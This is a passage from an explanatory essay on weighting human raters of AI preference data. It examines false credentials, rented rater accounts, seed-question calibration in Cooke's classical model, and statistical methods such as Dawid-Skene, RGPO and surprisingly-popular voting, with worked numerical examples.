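In *Do you really code?*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) tested people on another platform, Clickworker, and found that 42% of those who said they could program did not meet the researchers' criteria. In an earlier survey, Danilova's team had shown 129 self-described programmers a few lines of simplified code that printed "hello world" backwards. Only 33 correctly said what it would print.

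Other studies have found less misreporting. In a paid University of Pennsylvania survey about flu vaccination, between 10% and 23% of participants misled the researchers about whether they were eligible, according to Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie*. *A call for action on imposter participants* reports that up to 68% of researchers suspect fraud in online research, but that is little evidence of how many participants lie.

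If these rates applied to claimed pharmacists, they would lead to different decisions in the drug case. The claimant would outweigh three lay raters who are each right 55% of the time if up to 23% of claims were false, but would narrowly lose to them if 42% were. No study in this group measured false claims among people who rate AI answers for a living. These raters have more to gain from lying than survey participants do, but they usually face more checks.

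People can make false claims of expertise honestly. Danilova and colleagues note that people who write HTML, manage a website or use Excel may believe they have programming skill. To catch overclaiming, the researchers asked participants which of several obscure programming languages they had used, all but one of which were made up. An AI developer could likewise ask people who say they are pharmacists which medicines they have dispensed, and include some that don't exist.

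Most of the professionals in Burgman's workshops scored themselves slightly lower than their peers scored them, so qualified people don't always overrate themselves, at least in front of colleagues. This modesty shrank as status rose, and raters filling in a web form have no colleagues present to encourage it. Even honest self-ratings would be a weak basis for weights, because status had little to do with accuracy in those workshops.

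Checking a person's identity doesn't confirm their expertise. According to *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024), Prolific checks participants' passports when they join, but what they say about themselves remains unreliable. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the platform's filters as still mainly self-reported, so the researchers did their own screening based on participants' stated job, years of experience and use of AI. This can expose people who contradict themselves, but an impostor who keeps their claims consistent would still pass.

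### Verified accounts for sale

In AI training, the person who passed the checks may also not be the person doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a black market in accounts on Scale AI's platform Outlier. To open an account, workers provide a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. Once Outlier has verified the account, somebody else can rent or buy it.

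The reporters posed as a Spanish resident and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in their name. He said he prepared ten false accounts a day. They then posed as a Romanian and advertised for someone to work on an account for 40% of its earnings. Six people from Kenya replied. One said he had worked on a Canadian account the week before and that its owner paid him half. Another offered a team that could handle accounts for maths, physics and chemistry, and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

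These people were advertising their services, so their numbers may be exaggerated. Some were thieves. The reporters paid one seller $100 for an account and received only a demand for another $50. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it also monitors behaviour for signs of fraud and deactivates accounts where necessary. If Outlier really blocked 40 accounts run by the man who offered the team, its monitoring probably catches many such accounts.

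Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which summarises a Business Insider investigation, reports at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real or fake AI training accounts, about 40 of which have been removed. But a group can contain many buyers or almost none, so a developer can't work out from this count what share of its ratings come from rented accounts.

Much of the trade in rented accounts exists because Outlier pays people in richer countries more for the same work. The person who rents a Canadian account may be a good mathematician, so a rented account doesn't necessarily produce bad ratings, but the account holder's degree is no longer evidence about the ratings. A developer that gives extra weight to raters with verified credentials could be giving it to someone whose name and training it doesn't know.

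### What suppliers check and what they leave open

Suppliers combine several kinds of check. A journalist who applied to Outlier writes in The Tynan Files that the company asked for at least a bachelor's degree in a writing-related field from a "Top 50 University", along with a CV, a cover letter, a LinkedIn profile and a grade average. Applicants had to agree to a background check and a short video interview, then pass an exam. 凤凰网 reports that Mercor also required Katya to install monitoring software.

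A check through an employer can be simple. *‘Imposter participants’ in online qualitative research* describes researchers who asked staff of Britain's National Health Service to confirm their identity from a work email address. To confirm that a rater is a pharmacist, a developer would still have to check the professional register, since the health service also employs accountants and receptionists.

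| Check | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Passport, address and tax number | Who opened the account | Whether that person has any qualification |
| CV, online profile and interview | Whether the claims are detailed and consistent | Whether they are true |
| University, register or employer | Whether the person holds the degree, licence or job | How well the person judges AI answers |
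| Exam | Whether somebody could answer those questions | Who answered them, and whether the skill carries over |

These checks also put raters at risk, because they require companies to hold sensitive material. In 2026, Biometric Update reported a data breach at Mercor in which a hacking group posted samples of what it said was stolen data, including videos of contractors interacting with Mercor's AI systems. Stolen interview videos and identity documents could help impostors pass the same kind of check.

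Even when a licence is genuine and belongs to the rater, it may not show expertise on the item being rated. A pharmacist who has spent her career managing a hospital's drug supplies, for example, may seldom have dealt with drug interactions. Account labels such as "chemistry" or "medicine" can hide these differences, and a developer who gives an account's ratings the same expert weight on every item in its category will sometimes give that weight to a near-lay opinion.

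Her knowledge may also be out of date, because advice about drug combinations changes as new evidence appears and a degree never has to be renewed. More years in the job don't guarantee better judgement either. Danilova and colleagues cite a study of professional programmers in which the link between experience and skill was strongest in the first year and disappeared after about four years. A developer would learn more from her result on a recent drug interactions exam than from a 20-year-old diploma.

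Even a genuine expert may not put effort into every item. Liu and colleagues model a rater who either considers an item carefully or flips a coin. In the calculation about impostors who choose at random, a genuine pharmacist who flips a coin on 27% of the items counts the same as a claimant from a pool that is 27% impostors. Three lay raters who are each right 55% of the time outweigh either one. Good people can run out of attention for ordinary reasons. Katya's second assignment began at half past six on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she could no longer stay awake.

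In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), one contractor says they wanted to sabotage the training, so they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. A rater who consistently picks the worst answer should have a negative weight, but a developer who relies on a credential would give their votes a positive one. Shapley and Grofman describe an extreme case, a panel of three in which one unidentified member is always wrong. Any unanimous vote must match that member's vote, so it is certain to be mistaken.

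Cox mainly reports on contractors who get AI to do the work for them. Companies working on OpenAI projects have dismissed several people for this, and one contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor says that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Reviewers are told that AI-text detectors are unreliable and not to use them, so they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI text and suspiciously fast work. When a rater only clicks A or B, there is no wording to examine.

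A rater who consults a chatbot might well become more accurate, especially a lay rater facing a technical question. But if the pharmacist and the three lay raters all follow the same chatbot's advice, the developer has paid for four independent judgements but received only one, which may even reflect the preferences of the model being trained. A strong credential makes this harder to notice, because a rating submitted by an expert looks like the expert's own judgement even when it came from a chatbot.

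### Who the raters were

Researchers can weight the judgements in a published dataset by credential only if the dataset records who made each judgement. HumanSignal read 24 papers on human preference data in full and found that only six recorded who made the judgements. None of the 24 checked whether disagreements reflected stable individual judgements or noise. HumanSignal sells expert labelling, so it has an interest in finding fault with the alternatives, and 24 papers is a small sample. But if its count is roughly typical, most published comparisons can't be reweighted by credential.

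A dataset can also identify its raters without recording their credentials. With an anonymous rater number, researchers can see which votes came from the same person, and perhaps estimate that person's accuracy, but they can't see whether the person is a pharmacist. MultiPref goes further and distinguishes expert votes from crowdworker votes. A more useful record would include each rater's field, whether the credential was claimed or verified, and how and when it was checked. Datasets could include all of this without publishing names, though in a rare specialty the field and date alone might identify the rater.

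## Setting weights when nobody holds the answers

If a developer doesn't want to rely on the pharmacist's licence, it could decide how much weight to give her votes by testing her on questions with known answers or comparing her votes with other raters' votes. Either way, it needs some outside information about who is right, or has to assume that most raters are.

### Seed questions in Cooke's classical model

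Risk analysts have tested seed questions far more thoroughly than AI developers have. Their standard method is Roger Cooke's classical model, in which experts answer with ranges. They have used it for nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes an exercise in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Each expert gave a middle number, a low number that they thought had a 5% chance of being above the truth, and a high number that they thought had a 5% chance of being below it. The true answer was 200.

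The three numbers split the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, the truth should fall into a well-calibrated expert's bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. To measure how far an expert departs from those shares, the analyst calculates

$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of seed questions, $p_k$ is the expected share for each bin and $s_k$ is the actual share. The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated expert a $T$ at least this large. Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions each:

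| Where the true answers fell | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The overconfident expert's ranges should have missed about one answer in ten, but they missed six.

An expert could avoid most misses by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score. For one question, it is

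$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the share of all the plausible values that bin $k$ covers. Narrower ranges score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the average information score, and it drops to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the weighted panel its own best score on the seed questions. Calibration scores often differ by several orders of magnitude within a panel and information scores by much less, so experts can't make up for bad calibration by sounding precise.

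### Performance weights against equal weights

Early tests of the model used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the results. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this can't show whether the weights work on other questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies on that easy test. They then set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, scored both methods on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, performance weights beat equal weights in 42.

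The weighted panels won because their ranges were narrower, not because they were better calibrated. Their calibration scores on the held-out questions averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated panel would average 0.5. Narrower ranges have no obvious counterpart when a rater picks A or B.

Weighting also seems to bring the panel's best guess closer to the truth, but not by much. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' middle numbers produced errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted panel's, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges. Weighting reduced the remaining error by about 12%, in a comparison that reused the seed questions. A developer might likewise gain more from asking raters how sure they are than from weighting them.

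Critics doubted that performance weights beat equal weights. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and predicted it from the rest. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later found no significant difference across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so the weighted forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The same happens in reverse if the analyst removes a head, because the expert who gave the missing toss the lower probability always gains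 weight.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raise a different objection. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they point out that any set of unequal weights is itself uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid. A reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objects that they ignored the extensive public data on how experts had performed.

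The data give some support to both sides. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues left out three questions at a time. Seven of the experts received either all the weight or none, depending on which questions were left out. But experts do seem to differ by more than luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each study. If experts were interchangeable, the real panel's average calibration would exceed the typical shuffled panel's in about half the studies, but it did in 42 of 49. About three quarters of the 530 experts were so badly calibrated that chance was an unlikely explanation.

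Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both of these evaluations. The data are public, though, and other researchers have analysed them.

### From seed questions to unanswerable ones

All these tests use performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others. Analysts can rarely score the questions they care about, because the answers seldom become known. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if something specific to the seed questions caused the differences between experts, the results might not apply beyond those questions.

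The choice of seed questions therefore matters a great deal. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes a foodborne disease project that preferred questions whose answers nobody knew when the experts responded but that analysts would learn later. A quiz on settled drug facts doesn't require raters to weigh thin evidence, because a lay rater can look up the answers and a pharmacist can remember them. A developer could follow the WHO's example by collecting ratings on drug questions while a trial is under way, then scoring them once the results are in. These seed questions would arrive slowly, and questions that a trial can settle may be easier than ones that stay open for decades.

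Seed questions can at least detect trained knowledge. Cooke and Louis Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers did significantly better than the students on technical questions, in both calibration and information.

Relevant seed questions, however, are often related to one another, so a rater who misunderstands how one liver enzyme works may miss ten of them for that single reason. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that related questions can make a perfectly calibrated expert score badly. In three social science studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 unrelated ones.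 A developer will therefore need more seed questions the closer they are to the disputed topic, but beyond some point adding more hardly helps.

### When the answer key is wrong

Seed questions also depend on somebody having the right answers, and even carefully built answer keys contain mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined six physics benchmarks for AI models and found faults in all of them. Faulty benchmark material accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited, and in many cases the model was right and the official solution was wrong.

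Errors in an answer key add noise, and they can also reward raters who share them. Suppose that 10% of a developer's seed answers are wrong. A pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, whether or not the key is correct, scores 86%. Another pharmacist learned from the same outdated textbook as the person who wrote the key. She is right on 90% of the items with correct keys and agrees with the key on all the others, so she scores 91%, although her true accuracy is 81%. Before lowering a strong rater's weight, a developer should probably recheck the seed questions that rater missed, much as the physicists rechecked the models' supposed errors.

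### Learning reliability from the votes alone

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate raters' accuracy with no answer key at all. Huang and colleagues use it in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), their method for weighting inconsistent ratings. Let +1 mean that answer A is better, −1 that B is better, and 0 that they are equally good. (The RGPO paper switches the signs partway through.)

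Each rater $j$ gets a confusion matrix, a table of nine probabilities. The entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the chance that the rater votes $k$ when the truth is $t$. A rater who avoids taking sides has high numbers in the column for ties, and a rater who is always right has ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The algorithm doesn't know the truth, so it alternates between two calculations. It first treats the current tables as correct and works out how probable each verdict $t$ is for comparison $i$:

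$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_{ij}}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s vote and $\pi_t$ is the share of all comparisons with verdict $t$. With two possible verdicts and equally good detection of both, this amounts to the optimal-weight formula with estimated accuracies. The algorithm then treats these probabilities as correct and recalculates each rater's table:

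$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

The sums cover the comparisons the rater judged, and $\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]$ is 1 if the vote was $k$ and 0 otherwise. If a comparison is 90% likely to favour A, a vote for A counts as nine tenths of a correct answer. The algorithm also updates $\pi_t$ to the average of the new probabilities. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Each round fits the votes at least as well as the last, but the final estimates may not be the best possible fit.

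A rater's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries. The developer trains on the most probable verdict for each comparison and drops probable ties. It then multiplies each comparison's loss by a number that depends on how far the reliable raters agreed. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the two sides' shares of the total reliability, leaving out raters who voted for a tie, the default multiplier is

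$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+\tanh(1-H)\right], \qquad H = -P_A\log_2 P_A - P_B\log_2 P_B$$

In the drug case, suppose the pharmacist has a reliability of 0.8 and each lay rater 0.6. The pharmacist then holds 31% of the total, and the multiplier is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for an even split and 0.88 for a unanimous vote. A unanimous comparison therefore counts less than twice as much as an evenly split one, which may be why scaling the loss achieved so little on its own.

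Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with two small models, two datasets and three training methods, and measured three scores for each combination. Of the 36 scores, 32 rose and four fell, and they marked 15 of the rises as statistically significant. The largest rise was with SimPO, a method related to DPO, on a dataset called HelpSteer2, where RGPO raised a Llama model's win rate on hard prompts from 6.1% to 26.1%. But the same model had won 36.9% before this training, so RGPO recovered only part of the loss.

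It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from identifying reliable people. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who made each rating, so Huang and colleagues treated all the ratings in the same position on the list as one person's. RGPO still helped, which suggests that some of the benefit has another source. It may come from dropping disputed comparisons, since RGPO raised the share of ties on MultiPref from 12% to 29%. Removing ratings that people had marked as unsure or guessed gave the Llama model about half of RGPO's gain on hard prompts. Some raters with very low reliability scores had also judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

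MultiPref includes both credentialed experts and ordinary crowdworkers, but the RGPO paper doesn't report how their reliability scores compare. The comparison would be simple to make and would show whether experts agree more with the estimated verdicts, though not whether those verdicts are right.

### Seven raters share a misconception

Suppose ten raters compare 100 pairs of answers about drugs. Nobody votes for a tie, and the better answer is A as often as B. All ten are right on the 80 easy pairs. On the other 20, seven raters share a misconception and choose the wrong answer, so they are right 80% of the time overall. The other three are right on all 100.

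If the algorithm starts from the vote shares, it gives the seven's choice a 70% chance of being right on each disputed comparison. It then estimates $80 + 20\times0.7 = 94$ correct answers for each of the seven and $80 + 20\times0.3 = 86$ for each of the three. Those accuracies imply odds of about a million to one that the seven are right about a disputed comparison. In the next round, the algorithm estimates the seven's accuracy at 100% and the three's at 80%, when the true figures are the other way round.

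The scaled loss weakens the effect, with a multiplier of 0.59 on the disputed comparisons and 0.88 on the plain ones, but it still pushes the model towards the wrong answers. Asking each rater the same question twice, as Liu and colleagues propose, wouldn't expose the problem, because all ten would repeat their votes.

A few known answers help less than one might expect. Suppose the developer knows that the three are right on ten of the 20 disputed comparisons and fixes those verdicts. The algorithm still counts the seven as right on the other ten, so it credits the seven with $80+0+10=90$ correct answers and the three with $80+10+0=90$. All ten raters look equally reliable, and the majority wins the remaining disputes.

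The known answers help much more if the algorithm estimates reliability on the disputed topic separately. Knowing six of the 20 answers would then be enough. The algorithm initially credits each of the seven raters with $14\times0.7=9.8$ correct answers out of 20, just under half, so their votes count slightly against the answers they chose. Each round strengthens this effect until the other three raters' estimated reliability reaches 100%.

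### Reliability that changes with the topic

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested how much a developer could gain by sending every question to the rater who knows most about it. They used four simulated raters with different specialities to train a simulated robot to walk. The robot earned an average reward of 259 when the program picked raters at random and 890 when it picked the best one for each question. On a pole-balancing task, the reward rose from 396 to 756, with large differences between runs. But they gave the program each rater's exact speciality, which a developer would have to estimate.

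Estimating a rater's accuracy on each topic takes a lot of data. A pharmacist with 200 seed answers spread evenly across 20 topics has only ten per topic. Even a narrow topic may be too broad, because a doctor's success on one case may be a poor guide to the next. The developer could also use results from related topics, but somebody would have to judge how much to rely on them.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, look for raters who are consistently wrong, such as a contractor who deliberately picks the worst answer. Their trust value $\alpha_j$ plays the same part in the Bradley-Terry formula as a rater's $\beta$, except that it can be negative:

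$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ prefers } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The method learns the reward model and each rater's trust value together. If a rater's trust value is negative, the method reverses that rater's votes and learns from the reversed votes. It doesn't need several people to judge the same pair, which saves money on repeated ratings.

However, reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the votes alone can't show which version is right. Training starts with equal trust in every rater, so the larger side determines which version the method chooses. Hosseini and colleagues say the method needs a reliable majority. In simulations that met this condition, it chose the right version about 99% of the time. With seven mistaken raters and three correct ones, it could treat the three as saboteurs and reverse their votes.

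Hosseini and colleagues also describe work by Czempin and colleagues, who let a rater's coefficient vary with the context and use a small trusted set of examples to choose the final model. Together, these methods come close to what the disputed drug comparisons required.

### Surprisingly popular answers

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to pick out an informed minority's answer without knowing anyone's track record. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect most others to agree. People who know it is Harrisburg often also expect others to say Philadelphia. Harrisburg therefore gets more votes than the group predicted,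 so the method selects it even if most people answer Philadelphia.

Suppose the seven mistaken raters choose B and each expects 90% of people to do the same. The three correct raters choose A, but know the misconception is common and expect 80% to choose B. The average prediction for B is

$$0.7\times90\% + 0.3\times80\% = 87\%$$

Only 70% actually choose B, so A is the surprisingly popular answer and wins.

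But if the three think the right answer is obvious and expect only 20% to choose B, the average prediction falls to 69%. B's 70% is slightly more than expected, so B wins. With these numbers, the method works only if the three expect at least about 23% of people to choose B. A pharmacist who often corrects patients' beliefs about medicines might predict that well, but she would find it harder to guess how strangers will react to two unfamiliar chatbot answers.

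Prelec and his colleagues tested the method on questions about US state capitals, general knowledge and artwork prices, and on dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. An AI developer could try it by adding one question to the rating form. It wouldn't suit matters of taste, though, because an unexpectedly popular answer isn't more correct there.

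### A credential as a starting estimate

A developer doesn't have to choose between a credential and a track record. It can base a first estimate of a rater's accuracy on the credential and then revise it with seed questions. If the starting estimate is $p_0$, the developer treats it as worth $n_0$ answers, and the rater then gets $k$ of $n$ seed questions right, the new estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{n_0p_0+k}{n_0+n}$$

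With $n_0$ set to 20, an expert and a lay rater could easily change places:

| Rater | Starting accuracy | Seed questions right | Revised accuracy | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentialed expert | 70% | 24 of 40 | 63% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Lay rater | 65% | 32 of 40 | 75% | 0.62 | 1.10 |

The starting estimate matters less as the record grows. If both raters had answered 170 of 200 seed questions correctly, their estimates would be 83.6% and 83.2%, so the credential would add less than half a percentage point.

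The right $n_0$ depends on how much accuracy varies among people with the same credential. For pharmacists who average 70%, $n_0$ should be about 20 if the standard deviation of their individual accuracies is about ten percentage points. If it is only five points, the credential predicts each person's accuracy better, and $n_0$ should be about 83. Cooke's experts differed widely, which suggests that developers should keep $n_0$ fairly low.

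A developer can also learn the starting estimate from data. Cai and Li do this for users' attentiveness by fitting a distribution to the histories of many users, then updating the estimate for each one. They avoid seed questions because a platform can't choose what its users ask, but their method still needs outside information. If a user picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time, she may be fully attentive while 60% of people prefer that model's answers, or everyone may prefer them while she pays attention a fifth of the time and picks at random otherwise. Her clicks fit both explanations equally well, so Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen examples to find out how often people prefer the stronger model.

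A rater who only claims a credential should start with a lower estimated accuracy than one whose credential has been verified, and seed questions can help test the claim. Suppose 60% of claimed pharmacists are genuine and answer correctly 70% of the time, while the rest are impostors who answer correctly 55% of the time. If a claimant gets 24 of 40 seed questions right, the chance that she is genuine falls from 60% to 43%. If she gets 32 right, it rises to 99%. This assumes everyone within each group is equally accurate, so it exaggerates how clearly a short test can separate the two groups.

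These calculations also assume that a right answer to a seed question is equally good evidence of skill whoever gives it. A lay rater may get 32 of 40 right by looking up settled facts, but she will find little to look up about a disputed pair of drugs. A pharmacist with the same score can still draw on her training, so the credential might deserve some weight even after a long test. A developer could check this by comparing how pharmacists and lay raters with equal seed scores rated questions that were open when they rated them and have since been settled.
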